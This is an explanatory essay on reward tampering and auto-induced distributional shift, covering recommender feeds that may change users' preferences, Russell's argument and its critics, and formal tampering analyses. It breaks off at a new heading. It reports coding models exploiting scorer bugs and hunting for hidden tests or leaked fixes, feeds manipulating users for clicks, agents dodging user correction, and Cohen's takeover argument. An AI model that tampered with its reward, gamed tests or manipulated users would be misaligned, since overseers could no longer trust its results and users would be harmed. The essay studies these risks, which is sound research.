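# Reward-driven systems that change their environment, including people's minds, to raise their reward

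## The problem and the terms it needs

A recommender system is software that chooses which items (posts, videos, products) each user of a service sees. Suppose its designers judge it by how accurately it predicts what users will click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that such a system can score well either by making better predictions about the users it has or by changing the users so that their clicks become easier to predict. A news site could make clicks easier to predict by narrowing its readers' interests or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to guess. The designers presumably wanted better predictions about existing users, but accuracy rises either way.

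A system trained to maximise a number, its reward, can raise that number by doing its task or by changing the number's source (a sensor, a scoring program, or a person who clicks or gives a rating). Krueger and colleagues attribute this problem to designers specifying the end (accurate predictions, say) but not the means, because nobody can list every possible means and attach the right reward to each. When a system's own behaviour changes the data it later receives, they call the change auto-induced distributional shift. The term covers changes in who uses a service and in what a given user wants. The best-known example is Stuart Russell's claim that feeds which maximise clicks learn to make their users more predictable.

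In the standard vocabulary, the system that acts is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (2018), treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. The computation of the reward is also part of the environment, because it defines the task and the textbook therefore assumes that the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. This assumption is a modelling convention, and a real agent can often alter the computation slightly or indirectly.

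This happens in software, for example. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes how models reached impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code. The frequency now varies widely between models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that tests by the safety firm Gray Swan found reward hacking, a category that includes tampering with the scorer, in 0.8% of scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

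A recommender system's environment consists largely of people, including both users and the creators who supply its content. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) model users, recommender and creators as three coupled parts, each with an internal state that changes in response to the others' behaviour. Creators move towards formats known to attract engagement, meaning clicks, watch time and other measured use, and this changes the items the recommender can choose from. This can happen even if creators are wrong about how the software works. According to earlier research reviewed in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), some make more provocative material because they believe ranking algorithms favour it.

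### A feed that shows one item at a time

Reinforcement learning is training in which a system acts, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. One example is a feed that shows a user one item at a time. The state is the situation at a given step. It includes what the user has seen and clicked so far, as well as the user's tastes and mood, since these affect what happens next. The feed has a record only of what the user has seen and clicked, and must estimate the rest. The action is the item the feed shows. The reward is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of showing each item in each state, and training changes the policy.

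After each action the state changes, partly because of the action. A user who has just watched a video about a feud between two celebrities may be a little more curious about feuds than before. So the user's tastes are part of the state, and the system's actions can change them. The formalism makes no distinction between a person's tastes and a robot's battery level.

Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the current step onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

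G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward for the item now on screen, R₂ is the reward for the next item, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a click ten items later counts about 0.35 times as much as a click now.

The horizon is how far into the future rewards are counted. A designer can fix it, for example at a session of twenty items, or use the discount factor γ to give later rewards gradually less weight. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an agent with γ close to zero short-sighted. When γ is exactly zero, only R₁ is left in the sum, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent myopic.

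Suppose the feed chooses one of three items to show, and its choice determines how willing the user will be to click on every later item. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Item shown now | Chance of a click now | Chance of a click on each later item | Return at γ = 0 | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking video | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Celebrity feud, part one | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
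| Clickbait | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 |

The myopic feed ranks the feud video last, and the far-sighted feed ranks it first. At γ = 0.9, the weights of all the later steps add up to 9, so the feud video's expected return is 0.3 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.6. At γ = 0, the feed still collects a reward for each later click, but training credits that click to the item on screen then. The feud video therefore gets 0.3 and no credit for making the user keener. Its expected return exceeds the cooking video's once γ is above 0.5.

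Short horizons can be dangerous too. In the clickbait row, which follows an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), clickbait wins at the shortest possible horizon because the damage to the user's trust comes too late to be counted. A longer horizon counts that damage, which was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues also describe two ways a longer horizon can encourage influence. It allows kinds of influence that take many steps, and it gives the system time to recover any reward it gives up at first to influence people. The net result depends on the case, and they conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

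Most feeds in use are closer to the myopic end of this scale. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, these feeds estimate how likely a user is to engage with each item and show the items with the highest estimates; reinforcement learning for recommendation is still largely experimental.

### Incentives: present, revealed, pursued

The word "incentive" has a technical meaning in this field, and Krueger and colleagues split it into three separate claims about a system.

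An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise the system's score. For example, researchers who train a model normally hold back a test set, which is a batch of examples they will use to grade it. A model that fitted those examples exactly would get a perfect grade, so an incentive to fit them is present. But the researchers don't train the model on the test set, so the incentive stays hidden, meaning that no amount of training steers the model towards those particular answers.

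An incentive is *revealed* if the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. The news site in the earlier example would predict better if its least predictable readers left. A recommender that learns from one click at a time gets no signal about who leaves, which hides the incentive. If the designers add an outer procedure that trains several copies of the recommender and keeps the most accurate ones, departures affect which copies it keeps, which can reveal the incentive. The recommender may still not drive anyone away, because it may be too hard to learn which articles repel which readers, or another way to improve accuracy may work better.

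A system *pursues* an incentive when it acts on it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, studied language models that write code, for which the reward in training is often a passing set of tests. On hard problems, these models frequently find the answer somewhere instead of working it out. Gui then put them in an environment from which the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still looked for it. They searched the project's history for the official fix, inspected the version-control system's stored files directly, and searched the disk for a newer copy of the source code or for hidden tests. Gui argues that the models had learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. If that is right, an incentive present during training can leave a habit that persists where it no longer earns reward.

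The third claim is much easier to settle by observation than the second. A system may not perform a rewarded behaviour because the incentive is hidden from it, or because it lacks the capacity, training or luck to have found the behaviour. So good conduct in a weak system is poor evidence of how a stronger one trained in the same way will behave.

None of these terms implies that the system has intentions or awareness. A feed that ranks items by expected clicks can have an incentive to change its users in the same sense that the feud video scores 6.6 in the table. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) treat intent separately in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, where a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that they are not making a claim about the system's mind or moral status, and that designers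 remain responsible for what they build. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, even under this limited definition.

For some systems, there is evidence of more than an incentive. METR reported that the models that exploited its scoring code showed awareness that the users would not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. This finding is about those models, and no one could have inferred it from their reward.

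### Side effects, selected influence and objectionable influence

People discussing feeds and chatbots often conflate three claims, each of which can be true without the next: that a system changed people, that training made it do so because the change raised its reward, and that the people it changed have grounds to complain.

A system can change people as a side effect. Suppose a myopic feed shows a user cooking videos because the user clicks on them, and after some months the user has become a keen cook. That change played no part in the feed's choice of videos. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a method for removing incentives to control parts of the environment, but stress that a policy without such an incentive may still affect those parts systematically while pursuing something else.

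Influence is selected when the policy behaves as it does because of the change. One can test for this by asking what the policy would do if the change did not occur. If the feud video had no effect on later clicks, and the user went on clicking half the time, its return at γ = 0.9 would fall from 6.6 to 4.8. The cooking video would then have the higher return, at 5.0, so the far-sighted feed showed the feud video because of its effect on the user.

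Some definitions draw the line elsewhere. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare how a person's preferences develop under a policy with how they would have developed had the system done nothing. They say there is an incentive for influence when every optimal policy changes how preferences develop. This definition includes side effects of an optimal policy as well as influence that raises reward. It also depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is not obvious for a feed. It could mean showing random items, showing the newest items first, or having no platform at all.

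Whether influence is selected matters because selected influence may be more effective at changing people. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be like a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. People's beliefs mostly remain stable under influences in many directions, but a system whose reward depends on moving them in one direction has an incentive to find what works. This is a hypothesis, and Farquhar and colleagues call proving such stability an open challenge. Where there is no such stability, side effects can do serious harm. Krueger and colleagues cite a medical model that rated asthmatic patients as at lower risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively in the past. A hospital that relied on this rating to treat them less aggressively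 would put them in danger, even though the model would gain nothing from it.

A system's reward does not show whether a person would object to its influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give weight to awareness and consent. In their terms, someone who knows about an influence and agrees to it is being persuaded, not manipulated. They concede that classifying changes in belief or preference as harmful or beneficial will be politically fraught in realistic settings. But some selected influence is plainly welcome. In their example, a system that orders mathematics exercises would be useless if it did not change what students believe.

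A recent trial used such a system. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. All students had the same material and the same chatbot tutor. For a randomly chosen half, a reinforcement-learning algorithm picked the difficulty of each practice problem, while the others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The relevant state was the student's knowledge, which the algorithm estimated from solution attempts and chatbot conversations. To choose each problem, the algorithm simulated many possible sequences, found the one that led to the best predicted performance, and assigned the first problem in it.

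Formally, the tutor is the same as the far-sighted feed. The state is a person's mind, and the policy chooses items for their effect on it. The differences lie outside the algorithm. The students had signed up to learn Python, and the researchers measured their learning with a written exam instead of relying on the tutor's own estimates. Students sat the exam in person without AI help, and external graders marked it. Among the 770 students in the analysis, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher.

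## Russell's argument about feeds that maximise clicks

The Taipei tutor chose each practice problem for its effect on the student's mind. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that social media feeds similarly change their users' preferences, but to get clicks and without the users' agreement. He made the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping advanced AI under human control. The website Philosophies of Life reproduces most of the paragraph containing it.

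Feeds are usually designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what they present. Russell argues that the way to do this is to change what users like, rather than simply to show them what they already like to click on: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." The feed can then find items that the user will probably click on, and the company earns more. He says that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. He allows that some articles might attract die-hard centrists just as reliably, but finds it hard to imagine what they would be about. He writes that the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", here the user's mind, even though such algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent".

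*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post by Zach Freitas-Groff (zdgroff), quotes the rest of the paragraph, where Russell lists consequences including "the resurgence of fascism", the dissolution of the social contract on which democracies rest, and "potentially the end of the European Union and NATO". Russell grants that some humans helped the code bring these about.

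### Earlier and later versions

The core idea appeared before the book in *Unknowable Manipulators* (Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter, 2017), which treated the choice of posts on a social network as a reinforcement learning problem whose state includes an estimate of the user's mental state. A network funded by advertising might find that energy drinks sell well to tired students. Over a longer horizon, its algorithm might learn to sell more of them by disrupting the students' sleep. It might also sell dating-site memberships by encouraging a group of friends to talk in ways that leave one of them excluded and lonely. The operator need not intend any of this and might be unable to see it, because the strategies that deep neural networks learn are very hard to interpret.

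Albanie and colleagues argued for this claim by analogy with game-playing programs, such as one that learned to win an Atari boxing game by trapping its opponent in a corner. They did not test the claim on a feed. They limited it to a "sufficiently sophisticated" algorithm, although they thought existing technology was good enough to build one.

Russell added the idea that feeds make people predictable by making them extreme, and said this was already happening. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2018 (episode *Stuart Russell*), he said that users end up at "the nearest extreme or the nearest predictable point". He was more cautious about politics than he would be in the book, saying there was "a reasonable argument" that this was one of several things contributing to the destruction of democracy.

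Russell's later statements vary in strength. Around the time of his 2021 Reith Lectures, the New Statesman reported him making the argument in much the same words as in the book. In a June 2022 interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?*, he was asked whether algorithms are destroying society. He replied that "we actually don't know the answer", because the companies keep the data to themselves. He also said that feeds have learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". He co-authored one study of this kind. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, describes it as showing that certain recommender systems try to manipulate users' preferences and moods.

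In July 2023 Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" that feeds manipulate their users. His written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), bases the link between extreme views and predictability on common sense. In December he dropped the hedges again, writing in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum on AI, that recommender systems "learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies". He tends to hedge when feeds are the subject. He stated the claim as fact in the book and the December statement, where he was using feeds to illustrate the broader danger of machines pursuing badly chosen objectives.

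### Four premises and a worked example

Behind all these versions is an argument that feeds have an incentive to change their users. It needs four premises:

1. What users click on depends on their preferences.
2. The items a feed shows can change those preferences.
3. Some preferences yield more clicks than others, even when the feed shows every user the items that suit them best.
4. Training credits later clicks to the earlier items that made them more likely.

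An invented example with two kinds of user shows how the premises work together. Moderate users click on items that match their tastes with probability 0.4, and extreme users click on items that match theirs with probability 0.7. The feed can also show a moderate user a provocative item. The user clicks on it with probability only 0.2, but it has a 0.3 probability of turning them into an extreme user, whether or not they click. Extreme users stay extreme, and items that match a user's tastes don't change the user.

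By showing the provocative item, the feed gives up 0.2 of a click now. In return it gets a 0.3 chance of 0.3 extra clicks on every later item, which is an average gain of 0.09 per item. With a discount factor of γ, the weights of all the later items add up to γ/(1 − γ). The provocative item therefore pays when

0.09 × γ/(1 − γ) > 0.2

Multiplying both sides by (1 − γ) gives 0.09γ > 0.2 − 0.2γ, so 0.29γ > 0.2, and the discount factor has to exceed 0.2/0.29, or about 0.69. If the user is still moderate afterwards, the feed faces the same choice again, so it does better by showing provocative items until the user is no longer moderate.

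At γ = 0.9, a moderate user who sees only matched items is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4.0 discounted clicks, and an extreme user is worth 7.0. Let V be the value of a moderate user to whom the feed shows provocative items until the user turns. Then

V = 0.2 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 7.0 + 0.7 × V)

which gives V = 2.09/0.37, or about 5.65. The feed collects about 40% more discounted clicks by changing the user than by serving the user it has.

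The result depends on every premise. If provocative items changed nobody, showing them would be worth 2.0, half as much as showing matched items. If extreme users clicked on their matched items no more often than moderates do, V would fall to 3.46, and the feed would again do better to leave moderates alone. Extreme users would click no more often if preferences had no effect on clicks, or if preferences affected which items people click on but not how many. If training counted only the immediate click, the feed would choose the matched item, worth 0.4, over the provocative one, worth 0.2.

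The premise that items can change preferences has reasonable support. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, cite the mere-exposure effect, by which people come to like what they see often. They also cite a 2012 experiment by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, who secretly altered the answers participants had given about their own preferences. Many participants then changed their views to fit the false answers. This is evidence that preferences can change, but it doesn't measure how quickly a feed's items change them.

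Russell's claim that extreme users yield more clicks has weaker support, since he offers only common sense for it. Predictability helps a click-maximising feed only in so far as it makes it easier to find items the user will click on. A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable but yields no clicks. In the 2022 interview Russell dropped the word and spoke of people becoming "more susceptible to clicking". A predictable user also doesn't have to be political, since someone who watches every video about one football club would serve the feed just as well.

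Most feeds in use may not satisfy the premise about crediting later clicks, because they mainly rank items by the engagement expected now. There are exceptions. In the comments on zdgroff's post, Flodorner pointed out that Facebook had tried using deep reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. Facebook's method involved at least some short-term planning, though Flodorner could not tell whether a myopic method would have worked as well.

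Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Facebook, raised two other objections in a public exchange with Russell in 2019, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had dropped clicks for being the wrong objective and was presumably still optimising some other fixed one. His argument also applies to any measure of engagement that some kinds of user produce more of than others, but applying it to Facebook's new measure requires showing that the measure has this property, which Russell did not do.

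LeCun also said that engineers train AI systems in advance, and that the systems then carry out their task without regard to the objective and cannot come up with new strategies. This objection is weaker, because a system can learn the strategy during training. SamClarke, a commenter in the forum discussion, argued that the company deploys whichever model scored best in training, and that on Russell's account changing users is a good way to score well. But training rewards this only if the data includes what users did after seeing earlier items.

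### Is the effect large enough to matter?

zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes. What surprised him was the claim that feeds were already doing it. He thought that making people more predictable is hard, so that noise in the data would swamp the gain, as would the larger gain from showing people what they already want to click on.

Both doubts are about the size of the effect, and the worked example assumes an unusually large one, in which a single item turns 30% of moderates into extremists. The table lowers this percentage and keeps the other numbers the same. The last column is based on a hypothetical comparison between users who saw one provocative item and users who saw one matched item, which records whether each user clicked on one later item. It gives the group size at which the expected difference in click rates equals two standard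 errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from noise.

| Chance that one provocative item turns a moderate extreme | Discount factor above which showing it pays | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.69 | about 240 |
| 0.01 | 0.985 | about 210,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.9985 | about 21 million |

Noise is a serious obstacle for a small service but less of one for a large platform. Russell said in the World Economic Forum interview that social media companies have data on "trillions of events per week". Recording more than one later item per user would also reduce the numbers in the last column. However, the task is harder for a feed in use than in this comparison, because the feed has to separate the effect of each item from the effects of everything else the user saw that week, for a very large number of items.

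The time horizon is a bigger difficulty. In the bottom row, a click 700 items later has to count for about a third as much as a click now. Someone who looks at several hundred items a day gets through 700 in only two or three days, and Russell stresses that hundreds of small nudges a day can move a person a long way. But a feed that ranks items by the next click gives no weight to clicks even two or three days later.

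Two forum commenters replied to zdgroff. One, nora, argued that if preferences are malleable in this way, and the algorithms are strong enough to detect it, the pressure towards Russell's outcome is strong. She thought both conditions were probably met. The other, Ozzie Gooen, pointed to the many stories of years of partisan television making people more extreme, and argued that if news channels can do this, so can software that steers people towards them.

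zdgroff answered that these stories are anecdotes, probably with other causes mixed in, and that television changes people through prolonged exposure. To reproduce that exposure, a feed would have to recommend a long series of videos, and he expected the clicks on those videos to matter far more to its reward than any change in the viewer afterwards. The bottom row of the table illustrates his point. It takes a thousand provocative items on average to turn one moderate, and over that time the feed forgoes 200 clicks. At 0.3 extra clicks per item, it needs almost 700 further items to earn them back, even without discounting.

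He also distinguished changing what people want from telling them what exists. A viewer who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its next ten videos without any change in taste. Gooen thought the line between preferences and information was thin, and asked which side of it the division over abortion would fall on. The distinction matters a lot for how worried one should be. But both kinds of change raise later clicks, so the feed is rewarded equally for either, and one cannot tell from an increase in later clicks which kind it caused.

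### The simpler explanation

A commenter, reallyeli, asked why anyone should prefer Russell's explanation to a simpler one, in which a feed that maximises clicks shows people extreme political content because they click on it. The content may then make them more extreme, so they click on more of it and the cycle repeats, but in this account the change in users is only a side effect. zdgroff agreed that this explanation was simpler. He wrote that Russell seemed to have a reason for rejecting it, but could not work out what the reason was.

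The worked example reproduces this account if moderates click on provocative items with probability 0.5 instead of 0.2. Even a completely myopic feed then shows them provocative items rather than matched ones, which they click on with probability 0.4, and they turn extreme at the same rate as before. An observer who saw only what the feed showed and how its users changed could not tell this feed from the far-sighted one.

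A recent study of X's "For You" feed supports the simpler explanation. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the feed treats outrage as a sign of interest and shows users more content that provokes it. Ashton and Franklin describe another way users could become predictable without any learned strategy. Recommenders show popular items more often, which makes those items even more popular, and people grow to like what they see, so users' tastes converge on a narrow range of content. The recommenders' owners benefit from this even if nobody intended it.

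To separate the explanations, reallyeli proposed asking whether training would still select a feed that shows extreme content if that content did not make people more predictable. In the original example it would not, because provocative items would be worth 2.0 and matched ones 4.0. It would in the version where moderates click on provocative items half the time, because those items would then be worth 5.0. The guess in the thread was that real feeds are like the second version, since extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. Researchers have since turned this comparison into a formal test and applied it to a simulated news feed.

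zdgroff had a different experiment in mind, in which one group of people uses a recommender system and another does not. Both groups then move to the same environment, and the researchers check whether the first group has become more predictable. As reallyeli objected, this would show whether the recommender changed people but not why it chose the items that changed them. A better test for that, reallyeli thought, would offer the algorithm two items, one with a high chance of a click and one with a lower chance that polarises the people who do click. The provocative item in the worked example is much like the second of these, but nobody in the discussion knew of a real one.

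The two explanations call for different remedies. If a feed promotes extreme content because doing so raises later clicks, shortening the horizon removes the reason to promote it. If the content gets more clicks now, a shorter horizon won't help, and the designers have to stop treating every click as a sign that the user got something of value.

### From clicks to fascism, the EU and NATO

Russell's modest claim is that a feed has an incentive to change its users if the items it shows can make them click more in future and its training counts those future clicks. The arithmetic above establishes this, and zdgroff did not dispute it. Checking whether the conditions hold on a particular platform would require the click rates of different kinds of user, the rate at which items turn one kind into another, and how far into the future the training counts clicks. Showing that the platform's feed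 acts on the incentive would also require finding out whether it would choose different items if they had no effect on users. The companies hold most of this information, although outside researchers have measured some effects of feeds on real users.

The claim about fascism does not follow from the modest one, even if every premise is true. Russell told the Senate that the algorithms are "entirely neutral", and in 2018 he said they push people towards whichever extreme is nearest. If so, we would expect feeds to move people in several political directions, and in some directions unrelated to politics. To blame feeds for a resurgence of fascism, we would need evidence that they moved people towards the far right in particular, and moved enough of them to affect elections. Researchers could look for this by randomly assigning people to a click-maximising feed or a chronological one and following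 their political views for months. They would still have to compare the effect with those of television, economic conditions and the parties' own campaigns.

They would also have to distinguish between what the algorithms learned and how people used them. In the World Economic Forum interview, Russell said that a clickbait and disinformation industry had hijacked the feeds' power to change people. Albanie and colleagues give an example from the 2016 American presidential election, when companies seeking advertising revenue found by trial and error that targeted fake political stories drew clicks, and so produced as many as they could. In that case the companies did the optimising, and they could have done it with a feed that had no incentive to change anyone.

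Evidence that the social contract has dissolved would have to concern something like people's trust in institutions or their willingness to accept losing an election. People's opinions can become more polarised without the loss of either.

Russell's forecast of the end of the EU or NATO, which he qualified with "potentially", depends on several more steps. Feeds would have to reduce support for membership in a number of countries, governments would have to act on that, and enough members would have to leave for the organisation to collapse. An experiment on users could test only the first step. The others depend on treaties, party politics and events abroad, so even conclusive proof that feeds polarise their users would be weak evidence for them. Russell attributes the lack of large-scale experiments to the companies' secrecy, and in his July 2023 testimony he called for regulation that would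 give researchers access to the platforms.

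## Agents that tamper with the equipment that measures their reward

The feed in Russell's argument raises its reward by changing people, and outsiders can rarely check what those people would otherwise have wanted. The problem is easier to study when the reward comes from equipment, such as a sensor, a memory register or a scoring program, because researchers know what the equipment should record and can compare that with what it does record. Reward tampering is when a system raises its recorded reward by interfering with the process that computes or measures it, instead of by doing the task.

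### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) is an early formal treatment of this kind of tampering. It describes a "delusion box", a device that sits between an agent and the world and can rewrite everything the agent observes, using a program the agent writes itself. The paper then analyses which of four idealised agents would use the box.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observations. It can therefore program the box to show it a reward of 1 at every step. Whether it does so depends on how confident it is that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this, and r the average reward it expects per step if there is a box but it does not use it. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), because even the best possible world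 without a box pays only 1 per step. So the agent will use the box once

p > pr + (1 − p), or equivalently p > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 per step, the agent uses the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it may wait until it is 91% sure.

An agent whose goal is to observe a particular result makes the box display that result if this is quicker than achieving it. An agent that maximises correct predictions makes the box produce something easy to predict. Only an agent that maximises its knowledge of the environment has a reason to leave the box alone, because it learns nothing from observations it created itself.

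Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box has the same best policy as an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. The box supplies the maximum reward for as long as the agent's code survives, so the agent only needs to protect its code.

These agents are too powerful for any computer to run. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs. The results show that an incentive to tamper is present, but not whether training would reveal it to a real system.

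### What an agent can tamper with

The delusion box alters an agent's observations. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish this from tampering with the reward function, the rule or program that turns observations into a reward. For a cleaning robot, the observation could be a camera's photograph of the floor, and the reward function could be a program that scores the photograph for cleanliness. The owner corrects the program when it gives bad scores.

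- The robot tampers with the reward function if it rewrites the program to give every photograph full marks.
- It tampers with the feedback that trains the reward function if it forges a correction from the owner, or avoids the owner so that a generous error stays in place. Everitt and colleagues count this as a form of tampering with the reward function, since the robot again ends up with a program its owner did not intend.
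- It tampers with its observations if it hangs a picture of a clean floor in front of the camera. The program then works correctly on false information.

Everitt and colleagues do not count it as tampering when an agent exploits a badly chosen reward without interfering with anything. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. Its designers hope it will explore, but it earns the most reward by driving in circles. Protecting the equipment would not help, because it already records what the designers intended it to record.

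### Reading a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse tampering. These graphs show what an agent can affect and how those effects change its reward. A square node is the agent's decision, a diamond is a reward, and a round node is anything else that can vary. A solid arrow means one thing can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision means the agent knows the value of the node where the arrow starts when it decides.

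A diagram of the cleaning robot, leaving out the owner's corrections, could have these solid arrows:

- action → floor
- action → photograph
- floor → photograph
- photograph → reward
- weather → floor
- action → noise

If the robot checked the weather before acting, there would also be a dotted arrow from weather to action.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if it could get more reward by controlling that variable. The candidate variables are the nodes on any path of solid arrows from the decision to the reward. The floor is on the path action → floor → photograph → reward, which is how the owner wants the robot to earn its reward. The photograph is on that path and on a shorter one, action → photograph → reward, which bypasses the floor. The robot uses the shorter path when it hangs up the picture.

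Neither the weather nor noise is on a causal path from the robot's actions to its reward, because the robot cannot affect the weather and noise does not affect the reward. The robot may still wake the neighbours, but only as a side effect.

A path in the diagram means that the robot could have an incentive to tamper, but doesn't prove that it does. If the scoring program recognised every fake picture and gave it zero, the robot would gain nothing by hanging one up, even though the arrows would be the same. Without a path there is no incentive, so designers who want to rule out tampering try to remove the path. Moving the camera out of the robot's reach would remove the arrow from action to photograph, but Everitt and colleagues expect sufficiently capable agents to get around most physical defences and encryption. They prefer to change what the agent maximises.

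### Would an advanced agent tamper?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with the equipment that measures its reward. In their example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, a camera reads the number, and the agent receives the camera's reading as its reward. From its experience, the agent can't tell whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can find out by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward will match the card, and the agent's best plan will then be to keep the card there.

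The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers had in mind.
4. Testing the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. An agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that theory does not rule out, including control over its reward.
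6. It can probably beat less capable opponents, such as people trying to stop it, if winning is possible.

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay written for a prize competition, Cohen writes that if these assumptions hold, a sufficiently advanced agent that plans over the long term in an unknown environment would cause everyone to die. He puts the probability of such a catastrophe above 35%. Tampering would lead to extinction because the agent would compete with people for resources to secure its control of the reward, as *Michael Cohen*, a profile of him by the AI safety organisation LawZero, explains.

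The main objection is that a trained system need not have reward as its goal. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward. This may produce a system that aims to win a game, or merely has habits that help it win, and that never considers where its score is stored. Such a system would not run the test with the card. Cohen discussed this question in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

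His argument covers algorithms that explicitly plan ahead using a learned model of the world, so its relevance depends on whether training produces such planners. The objection is a good reason not to infer tampering from intelligence alone. It is less reassuring about a system that tampered during training and was rewarded for it, because training would strengthen the tampering whatever the system's goals were. The coding models that kept looking for leaked answers, even where none could leak, may have acquired the habit this way.

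### Judging plans by the current reward function

One remedy is for the agent to score every future it considers with its current reward function, including futures in which that function has changed. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A cleaning robot designed this way has nothing to gain from rewriting its reward function, because its current one would still give a low score to a future in which the floor is dirty.

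One example is a gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves and pushes objects. The agent is meant to push diamonds into a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly starts out giving +1 per step for each rock in the area and −1 for each diamond. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both values. Two other squares let the agent flip the values itself.

Suppose the board has one diamond and two rocks. After a correction, the agent can earn at most 1 per step, for the diamond. If it avoids the user and flips the value of diamonds, all three objects add to its reward and it earns 3 per step. A standard reinforcement-learning agent would do this if it found the best policy. Everitt and colleagues derived this by analysis and did not train an agent.

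Agents that judge futures by their current reward function behave differently depending on how they predict their own later actions. If an agent takes into account that a correction would change what it does afterwards, it avoids the user, because once corrected it would stop collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current function will guide all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or flip any values, so it accepts the correction and collects the diamond. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage.

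The remedy assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This is false when the reward comes from a user's tastes, because those tastes also affect what the user does. The remedy also assumes that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on later versions of the reward function.

Even then, the remedy does nothing about false observations. The current program also gives full marks to a picture of a clean floor. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine the remedy with a proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard, in which the reward function scores the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. A robot that has hung up a picture still has the information that the floor behind the picture is dirty. This approach requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate and the scoring program to interpret them correctly. *Wireheading,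 the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends the requirement for accurate beliefs because an agent without them will fail in much simpler ways, for example by drying its hair with a pistol.

### Decoupled approval

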